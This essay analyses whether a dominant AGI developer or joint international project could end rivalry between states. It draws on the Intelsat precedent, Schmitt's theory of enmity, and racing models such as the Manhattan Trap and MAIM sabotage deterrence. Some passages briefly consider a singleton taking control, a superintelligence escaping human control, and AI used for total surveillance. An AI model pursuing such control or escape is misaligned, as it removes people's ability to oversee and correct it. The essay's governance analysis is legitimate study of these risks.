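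It is hard to know whether a better plan would have worked. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he may have been unwilling to give it up on any terms. The starting positions were also much less equal than they are in AI. Only the United States had the bomb, so one side had to make concessions first. The United States and China both have laboratories near the frontier and could, in principle, stop large training runs on the same day. But the side that was ahead would give up more, and both would still need to agree on who judges violations.

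### Intelsat and its Soviet rival

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it thought a shared system would win more friends. It negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia and avoided the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country.

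The partners signed an interim treaty in August 1964. The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The American share was 61 per cent, Britain's 8.4, and France's and West Germany's 6.1 each. New members could take up to 17 per cent between them, which would reduce the existing members' shares but leave the United States with just over half. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

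Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so Washington could win these votes against a united Europe if it waited two months and persuaded those three, but it always needed some support from other members. In practice, according to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

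The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and obliged the United States to call a conference to discuss it. By then there were some 69 members, and Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the members wanted an international organisation rather than one dominated by the United States. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the United States wanted Intelsat to have a world monopoly, while Japan and most European countries wanted to keep the right to build regional systems that would give their own electronics companies some work.

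The United States, Intelsat's dominant partner, gave up power on schedule and offered to help possible competitors. The new agreements, which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate systems. The United States also controlled the rockets that Europeans would need to launch their own satellites. According to correspondence published by the US State Department, it offered to launch them if Intelsat made no finding against them, regardless of how the United States had voted.

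But all these partners were on the same side in the Cold War or at least friendly to the United States. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified intelligence memorandum, explains why the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. The Soviet Union would have received 0.5 per cent of the votes if it had accepted its invitation in 1964. It also saw Intelsat's aim of a single global system as hostile to its own satellites, and complained that the membership rules excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and Communist China.

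Moscow set up a competitor to Intelsat called Intersputnik, whose members signed their treaty in November 1971. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik International System* (1971, copy held by Japan's space agency, JAXA) gives every member one vote and lets a member opt out of a decision by objecting in writing. The members were still unequal in practice, because only the Soviet Union had the rockets and satellites. In 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and Intelsat had 83.

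The two systems nevertheless operated side by side. The CIA noted that the Soviet Union had become less hostile and wanted limited cooperation, and that the revised hotline between Washington and Moscow would use satellites from both systems. Intelsat did not end the Cold War or the contest in space, and Washington had founded it partly to win both. The Soviet Union could tolerate being outside Intelsat because it could still make telephone calls, broadcast television and defend itself with its own equipment. A state outside the only superintelligence project might not be able to defend itself.

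### With China or without it

The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the United States and eight friendly countries. If China stayed out, the main division would remain, with the American laboratories, the Dutch chipmaking machines and much of the allies' money and talent on one side. Forethought admits that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. The coalition could frighten Beijing more than an American national project would, because it would be stronger and would leave China with fewer countries to turn to. The proposal would also shut countries that are not in good standing out of trade in AI, a punishment the Soviet Union did not face for building Intersputnik.

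Bringing China in would remove that line only if each side could believe the other's promises. Forethought thinks sharing military technology would be easiest among the five English-speaking countries that already exchange intelligence. America and China lack that kind of trust. Forethought therefore leaves China off its list of founders, presuming that Washington would refuse to include it, but proposes inviting it to join later. It also leaves Taiwan off, to make the project easier for China to accept.

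The draft's interim terms are meant to make an unequal beginning acceptable, since permanent arrangements would have to replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat shows that such a promise can work, but everybody then expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans knew they would bargain from a stronger position later. AGI could instead widen the founders' lead so much that, five years after building it, nobody could make them reopen the terms. Forethought itself notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. A time limit could settle arguments among allies who already trust one another, but it gives China little protection in the years when it would be weakest.

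Benefit-sharing does more, because it gives outsiders something to lose. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to the models, trade in products developed with AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. For a small country with no hope of building AGI, this is a much better deal than it could get by racing. China has more to give up, and would get roughly 1 per cent of the project. Half of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. China's share would be about twice what Intelsat offered the Soviet Union.

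China could buy more shares, but even if it bought every share on sale, it would have only about 24 per cent, too little to block a two-thirds majority. The founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass any major decision they agreed on. China would get richer, but it could not change the constitution or stop others from changing it.

Wider ownership does not require a single project. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that companies keep building AGI within a government framework, with shareholders from many countries and safeguards against expropriation. Its supporters think this would be more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would have a financial interest in the developer's success. But Chinese shareholders would not control what the American government does with the technology, so China would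 still have most of its reasons to compete.

Verification is central to the problem, and the proposals have a reasonable answer to part of it. MAGIC limits computing power because chips and data centres are physical things that inspectors can find and count. If a large training run needs a large data centre, China and the United States could check each other for a second project without learning each other's secrets. However, Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better algorithms will let developers build the same capability with less computing power. The limit would then have to fall, and inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones. Inspections would become more intrusive, and cheating would become easier to hide.

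Even perfect inspection would only guard against a secret project. Members would still need a way to respond if one of them seized the shared project, and a way to make a superpower obey after inspectors caught it cheating. Forethought's switches and divided weights address seizure, but only the founders would have them. If China had them as well, it could stop the project whenever it disliked the result, and Washington would probably object to that as strongly as Baruch objected to the Soviet veto. Forethought leaves open whether any mechanism could enforce the treaty once one member had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

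## The argument that enmity outlasts any concentration of power

Every plan for a joint project needs somebody to decide when a member has broken the rules and what to do about it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that politics rests on such decisions. If the members decide that a state has put itself outside the agreement and that they may use force against it, they have named an enemy, even if the treaty uses another word. Schmitt expected people to go on dividing into hostile groups however few centres of power remained. He joined the Nazi Party, which is a reason to look closely at what his argument could be used to justify.

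### Friends and enemies

In *The Concept of the Political* (1932; English edition 2007), Schmitt argued that political judgements come down to friend and enemy, just as moral ones come down to good and evil and economic ones to profit and loss (§2). The enemy need not be wicked, and trade with him may even be profitable. He need only be so alien that the two sides might, in the extreme case, fight. Schmitt thought only the people involved could tell whether that case had arrived, so no rule or neutral judge could settle it.

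He meant public enemies (§3). Personal hatred is neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone an enemy in this sense. Such enmity exists only between groups that might really kill each other. He denied that he was praising war and accepted that avoiding it could be the reasonable policy.

People can become enemies over anything (§4). A church becomes political once it can send its members to war or forbid them to go, and so does a social class once it treats another class as an enemy to fight. The subject of a dispute therefore doesn't show whether the dispute will stay peaceful. Schmitt thought that when people are ready to kill over a religious or economic question, the needs of the fight take over from the original motive.

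An AI company could pass the same test. If it could stop its government from fighting a war by withdrawing its models, the government would no longer be sovereign in Schmitt's sense. If it could also choose whom to fight, it would in effect be a state. Anthropic did not come close to either power in its dispute with the Pentagon, since American forces were using Claude in Iran at the time.

According to Schmitt, a state has the power to ask its people to die and to kill (§5). In normal times it keeps the peace at home, but in a crisis it may also declare some of its own people enemies. A nation that gives up this power is still subject to politics, because a stronger nation will protect it and decide who its enemies are. A country that let an American developer's AI run its air defences might give Washington a large say in whom it defended itself against.

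Schmitt also thought that military technology might leave only a few states with enough industry to hope to win a war. Smaller states might have to give up the right to make war. He saw no reason to expect this to end enmity, since the number of political groups had risen and fallen many times before.

### What a world state would be

Schmitt concluded that a state covering the whole earth could not exist, because every political group needs a possible enemy (§6). If war and civil war ever became impossible everywhere, he thought, people would still have art, trade, law and entertainment, but they would have neither politics nor a state. They would be connected only in the way that tenants of one building or customers of one gas company are. He wrote that he did not know whether such a world would come.

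Schmitt was more interested in who would hold the "frightening power" of an organisation that ran the world's economy and technology. He dismissed the hope that everything would run itself without anyone governing. He thought that whether people could do without government depended on whether they were dangerous, and claimed that every genuine political theory assumes they are (§7). Even if an AI did the governing, somebody would have to choose its goals and settle the cases that its constitution does not cover, as Forethought points out. Schmitt, following Hobbes, had made the same point about law, arguing that a government of laws still leaves the people who write and apply them in charge.

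Those people would probably claim to act for everyone. Schmitt distrusted that claim because humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet. A state that fights in humanity's name is still fighting other human beings, and is claiming for itself a word that applies equally to them. He adapted a line from the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He thought such wars would be especially cruel because the enemy is treated as a monster to be destroyed, not just driven back behind his own borders. He said the same of a war to end all wars (§3).

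The ruling power might not call its actions war (§8). It could cut off a country's credit or raw materials, wreck its currency, and treat any resistance as the first act of violence. Schmitt listed the words that would replace "war", such as sanctions, pacification and international police. A dominant developer could also coerce a country by shutting it out of models that its hospitals and power stations had come to depend on.

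Schmitt had a test for international bodies that applies directly to a joint AI project. A truly universal league would have to take the right to make war away from every group on earth without acquiring that right itself. Otherwise it would be an alliance, however many members it had. Schmitt accepted that the League of Nations did some humanitarian work. A shared laboratory that gave away medicines could also count as doing humanitarian work, but its members would need to enforce the ban on everyone else's large training runs. If they would bomb a secret data centre to do so, they have pooled the right to make war rather than given it up.

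### Technology as a battlefield

Some people hope that AI will make old conflicts pointless by creating plenty or finding answers everyone can accept. Schmitt described four centuries of similar hopes in his 1929 lecture "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations". After fighting over theology in the sixteenth century, Europeans looked for a subject on which they could agree. Their leading thinkers turned to metaphysics and natural science in the seventeenth century, morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth. Each new subject seemed neutral at first, but people then found ways to fight over it.

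Schmitt argued that technology is not neutral precisely because it serves everyone, since any side can use it as a weapon and nothing in a machine determines what it is for. It had seemed to end the search for neutral ground because technical problems have clear solutions and the postal service delivers everybody's parcels, whatever is in them. But the printing press had led to a free press, while in Schmitt's own day monopolies ran radio and censors controlled film. He thought the important question was what kind of politics would be strong enough to master the new technology, and what groups of friends and enemies would then form.

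Even if Schmitt was right about these four centuries, the searches for neutral ground partly succeeded. German Catholics and Protestants no longer kill each other over doctrine, although Germans later fought over other things. Similarly, a dominant developer might end the rivalry between the United States and China, but new enmities could follow. Whether that counts as success depends on how bad the new enmities are.

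Millerman School, which teaches political philosophy, applied the lecture to AI in notes for a talk about open models, whose weights anyone can download. People who favour closed laboratories want a responsible custodian to hold dangerous capabilities in reserve. People who favour open models want to spread power out so that nobody can dominate. The school warns that some supporters of open models speak for all humanity, as if nobody could be on the other side. This is a fair use of Schmitt, but the two camps are not close to killing each other, so by his standard they are still only opponents in a debate.

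After the Second World War, Schmitt came to fear that technology would change people themselves. Suuronen, in *The Rise of the Homme Machine*, traces this fear through the notebooks Schmitt kept from 1947 to 1958. Schmitt thought the book that best described the coming age was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the authorities breed and condition people to be content. He believed that once planners could standardise human nature, the old assumptions about what people are like would lose their meaning.

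The notebooks reveal a gap in Schmitt's earlier argument. In 1932 he based the permanence of politics on the belief that people are dangerous, which would no longer be true if a developer's AI could reliably make them docile. People would then lose the motive to fight as well as the means, the outcome that supporters of a dominant developer find hardest to promise. Schmitt would have considered this worse than the enmity it ended, and many people who reject the rest of his thought would agree.

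### Three world orders and three kinds of enmity

In 1955, Schmitt wrote an essay on the new *nomos* of the earth, using a Greek word that usually means law for the way that powers divide and order the world. He saw three possibilities, and Noema's *The New Nomos Of The Planet* quotes the first two. One superpower might win, making the division between East and West the last stage before the complete unity of the world. Or the United States might take over Britain's former role and keep the balance among the other powers by dominating sea and air. The third possibility was a balance among several large blocs, or *Grossräume*. *The Long View*, a blog review of Schmitt's book on the subject, remarks that writers on geopolitics still choose among much the same three.

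All three have counterparts in AI. One developer could win outright, the United States could control the best chips and models while leaving other states independent, or several blocs could each build their own. Schmitt favoured the blocs, but he worked out the idea between 1939 and 1941, when Germany was conquering the bloc it meant to lead. According to *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026), his model was the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century American warning to European powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere. Each bloc would have a dominant power that kept outsiders away. Such a balance might restrain Washington and Beijing, but it would offer little to a small country that disliked the leader of its own bloc.

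In *Theory of the Partisan* (1963), a short book on guerrilla fighters, Schmitt distinguished three kinds of enmity. In conventional enmity, two states fight by agreed rules and later make peace. In real enmity, a partisan defends his home against an invader and can stop when the invader leaves. Absolute enmity has no such stopping point. Schmitt blamed it on Lenin, who defined the enemy as a class that existed in every country and that revolutionaries had to destroy.

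At the end of the book he connected absolute enmity with nuclear weapons. He argued that people who are ready to wipe out whole cities have to believe the inhabitants deserve it, or else see themselves as monsters. More destructive weapons would therefore produce more intense hatred. Superintelligence could have the same effect if its owner used it to threaten annihilation. But Forethought imagines a leader that disarms everyone without bloodshed, and such a leader has less need to think of the losers as worthless.

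Schmitt's partisan is tied to his own land, which makes this part of the theory look dated. Genealogies of Modernity's *Schmitt and Technological Friendship* objects that groups such as al-Qaeda and ISIS recruited across borders over the internet and were held together by ideology rather than territory. This counts against Schmitt's hope that states could contain enmity, but not against his 1932 definition, under which people can group themselves around anything. It also suggests that a dominant developer could have enemies who control no country.

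### One developer, tested against the theory

Market dominance, a national project and probably even a joint project would leave some armed states outside, and those states could fight whether or not Schmitt is right. The case that tests his argument is a developer that uses a decisive strategic advantage to disarm everyone else and become a singleton.

If nobody could ever fight again, Schmitt would deny that the resulting world authority was a state, because he defines a state as something with possible enemies. That definition doesn't show that such an authority could not exist, or that it would soon collapse. If a singleton kept the peace for a thousand years, Schmitt could object only to calling it political.

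Schmitt's definition even supports the opposing view, that a concentration of power could end enmity. He defines enemies as groups that could fight, so people who can never organise cannot be enemies, however much they hate their ruler. A developer that kept its opponents from organising would have ended enmity in Schmitt's sense without changing anyone's mind. The absence of enmity in this sense is therefore a poor guide to whether such a world is good.

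Schmitt's most useful prediction is that when domestic quarrels become the only political ones, any war they may lead to will be a civil war (§3). Suppose nine people control the only superintelligence and split five to four over who may change its constitution. In a world with several laboratories, the four could leave and join a competitor. With only one, they might never get another chance, so they have a strong reason to seize the data centres before the vote takes effect. Concentration would remove the outside rivals but make control of the one remaining project worth far more.

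Schmitt considered civil war the worst kind of war. In Cesarale and Pasquinelli's account of his prison writings, both sides in a civil war belong to the same legal order, and each uses it to deny that the other has any rights. Under a single world government, every war would be a civil war. But the prediction assumes that the developer has a board that could split. This would not be the case if one person had sole control of the AI, or if the AI itself ruled.

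Schmitt's other prediction, that enmity is always possible, is almost impossible to test. Even eighty years of peace between two countries would not refute it, because they might still fight later. The prediction is also much weaker than a claim that enmity will occur. Schmitt does not try to show that new enemies would be likely to form and able to act, which he would need to do to establish that a dominant developer would fail to end rivalry.

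### Schmitt's politics and his critics

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 and published defences of the regime, some of them antisemitic. An SS newspaper attacked him in 1936, but Hermann Göring protected him and he kept his post at the University of Berlin. After the war, the Allies held him for eighteen months without charging him, and he never held a university position again. The political theorist Tracy Strong tells this history in the foreword to the English edition and lists the many writers on the left and right who have drawn on him.

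Critics disagree about whether anyone should learn from Carl Schmitt. A reviewer in *The American Interest* (2005) describes Schmitt's "learned apology" for the Nuremberg race laws, and reports that even a respectful critic, Gopal Balakrishnan, admits that Schmitt may have had no fixed doctrine. *Reading Schmitt geopolitically*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, quotes Mark Neocleous, who called it "a dangerous political manoeuvre" to treat a fascist as a partner in debate. In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (Mouffe, 1999), however, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe and other writers on the left treat Schmitt as an adversary from whom liberal democrats can learn, despite what she calls his moral flaws.

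Schmitt's record doesn't by itself refute his argument, but it does expose a fault in it. He warned that people who fight for humanity will treat their enemies as less than human, yet he defended the Nuremberg laws of 1935, which took citizenship away from German Jews. His theory gave no grounds for objecting to those laws, because it holds that only the group itself may judge who threatens its existence and that no moral rule can override that judgment. His account of how wars become cruel is also incomplete. Germany's war in the east from 1941 was among the cruellest in history, and its leaders fought it for one race, without claiming to speak for humanity. If enmity can become absolute without any universal ideal, then avoiding a world government doesn't protect anyone from it.

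### Peace inside large states

The best evidence against Schmitt may be that ordinary states keep large, diverse populations mostly at peace. India has over 1.4 billion people, several large religions and hundreds of languages. It has riots and insurgencies, but most Indians never expect to go to war with each other. If one government can manage this for so many people, it is hard to see why a larger population should make peace impossible.

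Schmitt agreed that a normal state pacifies its own territory. He would probably reply that a common enemy holds such a state together, and German history partly supports this. Bavaria fought against Prussia in 1866, fought beside it against France in 1870, and joined the new German Empire in 1871. But Bavarians did not go back to war with other Germans when France stopped being an enemy. A foreign threat may help create a state that later holds together without one.

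Peace within countries shows that people can stop fighting former enemies once they share a government that protects them. But every state so far has had other states outside it, so no historical case can settle whether people could do the same with nobody left outside.

### Strauss, Kojève and Kant

The philosopher Leo Strauss published notes on Schmitt's book in 1932, which the English edition reprints. He points out that Schmitt calls politics inescapable but also admits that a world without politics may come. Politics is therefore inescapable only as long as at least one opposition remains that could lead to war. Schmitt expects one to remain because people are dangerous, but he presents this as a supposition, and someone might reasonably try to make people less dangerous.

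Strauss then asks why Schmitt wanted politics to survive. Schmitt claimed only to describe the world, but his list of what a world without politics would contain ended with entertainment. Strauss takes this word as evidence that Schmitt was disgusted by a life in which nothing was worth dying for, and that he defended enmity because it kept life serious. Readers who do not share that disgust can accept much of Schmitt's description and still hope that politics in his sense will end.

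But Strauss also gave a reason to doubt a purely technical peace. He wrote that people can usually agree on the means once they have agreed on a goal, but they always quarrel over what is just and good. They can be sure of agreement only if they stop asking what is right. The first AGI project would face this problem when it wrote its AI's constitution. Engineers could perhaps ensure that the AI followed the text, but they could not use engineering to determine what the text should say about abortion, blasphemy or the ownership of land.

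Strauss returned to the subject in a debate with Kojève, whose final state would recognise all its citizens as equals and so leave them nothing to fight over. They published their exchange in 1954 in an edition of Strauss's *On Tyranny*. Strauss doubted that people would be satisfied. He argued that if nobody had to fight or work, no great deeds would be possible, and some people would revolt against the state for that reason alone, even with nothing to put in its place. He expected the state to perish sooner or later.

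Kojève had already answered in a letter of 1950 that the final state would no longer contain human beings in the historical sense, only contented automata who enjoyed sport, art and sex. He added that it would lock up the discontented as sick. Strauss feared something similar. He thought a universal tyrant with modern technology could hunt down even modest attempts at independent thought, leaving philosophers nowhere on earth to flee.

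Strauss's two fears imply different outcomes. If people always revolt in the end, the last state will eventually fall, but if the tyrant can detect every dissenting thought, revolt may never begin. Strauss wrote before computers could read private letters, and advanced AI would make the second outcome much more plausible. Kojève could consider the resulting peace final, but Strauss would see it as the end of humanity.

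Immanuel Kant faced the same choice in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted war to end, but he preferred separate states, even if they might fight, to a single monarchy that had absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose force as a government grows larger, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, crush whatever was good in its subjects, and finally collapse into anarchy. He recommended a federation of free states instead, and thought differences of language and religion would help keep peoples from merging.

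Kant's prediction of collapse depended on the limits of government in his time. An emperor could not watch a distant governor, and his orders took months to arrive. If Bostrom is right that surveillance could keep a singleton stable, there is much less reason to expect anarchy but still as much reason to fear despotism.

### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has done more than anyone to bring Schmitt into arguments about technology. Cesarale and Pasquinelli trace this to "The Straussian Moment", an essay he presented at Stanford in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel took from Schmitt the idea that a people who refuse to recognise their enemies will end up helping them. He also wrote that, without an alien invasion, a world state that united humanity politically would be "a logical impossibility".

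This is right in Schmitt's terms, but only by definition. Thiel evidently thinks world government is possible in some sense, since he also fears it. In a 2022 interview he said that people should be at least as scared of "the one-world totalitarian state" as of Armageddon. He called that state the Antichrist, and lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. This theme also comes partly from Schmitt, who was fascinated by the *katechon*, a mysterious force in one of St Paul's letters that holds back the Antichrist. Schmitt applied the idea to the Roman Empire and, much later, to statesmen who had slowed the advance of communism.

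Millerman School quotes a 2020 preface in which Thiel wrote that AI could in theory let a government run an entire economy from the centre, and that it was no coincidence that China's Communist Party liked it. He thought strong cryptography, by contrast, pointed towards a decentralised world. On this view, a dominant developer that promised to protect everyone from AI might become the tyranny people should fear most.

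Thiel's critics think he applies the warning selectively. In the 2004 essay, he suggested that secret cooperation among intelligence services offered a better path to an American peace than the United Nations. Palantir, which he had helped found about a year earlier, sells data analysis to Western governments. Cesarale and Pasquinelli call his theology a marketing cover for private intelligence work and argue that his Antichrist is mostly a name for China. They infer much of this motive from his business interests, and they see no need to reconstruct his closed lectures before criticising them. But the charge of selectivity holds even if Thiel is sincere, because Schmitt's question about who would hold the frightening power applies to a secret American network as much as to a world government.

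Thiel's remark about aliens also raises a possibility that he does not pursue. Schmitt said that humanity has no enemy on this planet, but a superintelligence that had escaped human control might become one. A political union of all humanity would then make sense even in Schmitt's terms. It would still be fragile, because some people might prefer the AI's rule to their neighbours', and governments would have to agree that the AI was an enemy before it had defeated them.

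### Mouffe's case for several poles

Mouffe keeps Schmitt's view that conflict is permanent but rejects his conclusion that it has to be between enemies. In *On the Political* (2005), she describes a milder relation between adversaries, which she calls agonism. They want to defeat each other, and no argument will reconcile their aims, but each accepts the other's right to exist and to oppose. A parliament can turn enemies into adversaries by giving them a place to pursue their conflict without violence.

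Mouffe also argues that people who have no legitimate way to oppose an order keep opposing it and become more hostile. One of her examples is Austria, where the two main parties governed together for years and Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party grew by presenting itself as the only alternative. She makes the same argument about the world after the Cold War. The United States was so dominant, and so sure that its model was universal, that states and movements that rejected the model had no accepted way to say so. She thinks this helps explain terrorism, though she does not excuse it.

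She therefore opposes both American dominance and a cosmopolitan world government. She wants several regional poles, each with its own institutions and understanding of democracy and rights. Applied to AI, her view would favour several developers in different parts of the world over a single one, even a well-meaning one. By her standard, a joint project would be better than a national one, but only if a member that lost a vote could keep opposing the decision without being treated as a danger to humanity.

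Mouffe's argument is more useful than Schmitt's for judging a dominant developer because she explains what makes hostility worse, and a developer could act on that. It could publish its rules, let outsiders appeal against them, and allow other countries to adapt its models to their own laws. But several poles would not automatically treat one another as adversaries rather than enemies. Within a democracy, Mouffe expects opponents to share a commitment to liberty and equality while disagreeing about what those words mean. Washington and Beijing share much less than that. Without any common rules, several poles might be enemies, each with its own superintelligence.

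## The argument that the attempt to dominate creates rivals

Schmitt and Mouffe mostly ask how people would behave under a power that already dominated them. But a developer needs time to become dominant, and other states can act while it is still trying. If the attempt frightens them enough, they may speed up their own work, steal the developer's work, or attack the developer. An effort to end rivalry would then make it worse, even if dominance itself would have brought peace.

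Other states may react both to what the leading state does, such as merging its laboratories, and to what its officials and executives say, especially repeated claims that they are in a race when no one else is competing.

### One Western project and China's response

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if all Western work on AGI were merged into one project. Western companies would no longer race each other. But teams inside the project might still compete, and governments could also slow the race without a merger by regulating separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger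 would remove some of these incentives.

The effect on the race with China depends mainly on how far ahead the United States is. Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American development could, paradoxically, reduce racing, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later, as Aschenbrenner also argues. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. Pooling all the West's chips in one project might let the West reach that point with more time to spare.

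China might respond, however. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, and merging its laboratories brings AGI six months closer. If China changes nothing, the American lead grows to 15 months. If China also merges its laboratories and saves eight months, the lead shrinks to seven months, and both countries develop dangerous systems sooner than they would have otherwise.

The merger might also save less time than its planners expect, because a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China could try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even if the government gained a larger lead, it might not use it to pause, because it would have trouble explaining to voters why it had merged its laboratories to beat China and was now letting China catch up.

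The effect on model theft is harder to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might try harder and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

Their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the United States and China. They might be wrong if China has too few chips to respond, or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly. They lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power at home, and they warn that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. These are informed guesses, because no government has yet merged its country's AI laboratories.

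A shortage of Chinese chips would not necessarily make the merger safe, either. If China could not catch up by building its own systems, it would have more reason to steal the American ones or stop the Americans from finishing them.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should conclude that racing is extremely dangerous. They take two assumptions from that case, without claiming they are true, and examine what else would follow.

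One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, the system would have to improve too quickly for other states to keep up, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrents. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

The other assumption is that states understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. The case for racing depends on the same assumption. Its supporters say that the United States must race out of fear of what China would do with superintelligence, and China would have little reason to race if it did not understand what superintelligence could do.

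If both assumptions hold, Beijing would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project was complete, because others could no longer resist a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that China might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. For China, both attacking and relying on American goodwill to survive would be enormous risks.

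China could also try to keep up by stealing the American project's results. If secrets leaked, the United States would have funded its rival's programme as well as its own, but preventing leaks would close off China's safest way of keeping up and make an attack more likely. Tighter security may also make an attack easier, because moving the whole project to a few heavily guarded sites would keep out some spies but leave fewer targets for missiles to destroy.

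Katzke and Futerman look for ways out of the trap and find three:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. It would have to hide its energy use, construction, chip purchases and the movements of its researchers, when even the original Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies.
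- China might think it had a good chance of winning and decide not to risk an attack. But the race would then be so close that neither side could afford to pause for safety, which was supposed to be one of the benefits of a lead.

The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, such as Aschenbrenner, but it is less clear that governments hold them. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and they doubt that an attack would certainly destroy the rival's programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

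Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike also weaken the argument for the trap, since a state that can still retaliate has less need to attack first. But Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. China might attack to prevent a disarming strike that the United States could not have carried out.

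War games offer a little evidence for this argument. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the players in a game about superintelligence already accept that it is coming, while real leaders would have to reach that conclusion from disputed intelligence reports.

If racing is this dangerous, each side should prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 8 points, the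 required chance would rise to one in three, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman put it at only 2 because they think the winner would still face a risk of war, might lose control of its AI, and could lose its democracy to whoever controlled the system.

A state also needs a way to know that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. In the Kreps collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much less hopeful. They argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman's view may fit a secret government project, but today's frontier companies sell their best models to the public and use them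 to help build the next ones, so an inspector would struggle to distinguish commercial work from an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope that the same fear of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation in which no state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, because each expects that rivals would sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

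Rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project whether or not the developer kept control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could let the developer dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to begin with spying and covert interference with training runs, and say it could then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They consider such attacks relatively easy and think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

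To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of people seriously considering preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons while only the United States had them, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The examples show that a coming shift in power can make even cautious people think about striking first. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. A threat of sabotage will not deter a rival that expects the same restraint.

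Sabotage also has a tighter deadline than nuclear retaliation. A submarine can fire its missiles after an attack, so the attacker has to fear retaliation even if the first strike succeeds. A saboteur has to act before the rival's project is finished, and could fail to learn what the rival is building, misjudge when it has gone too far, or start a larger war by trying to stop it.

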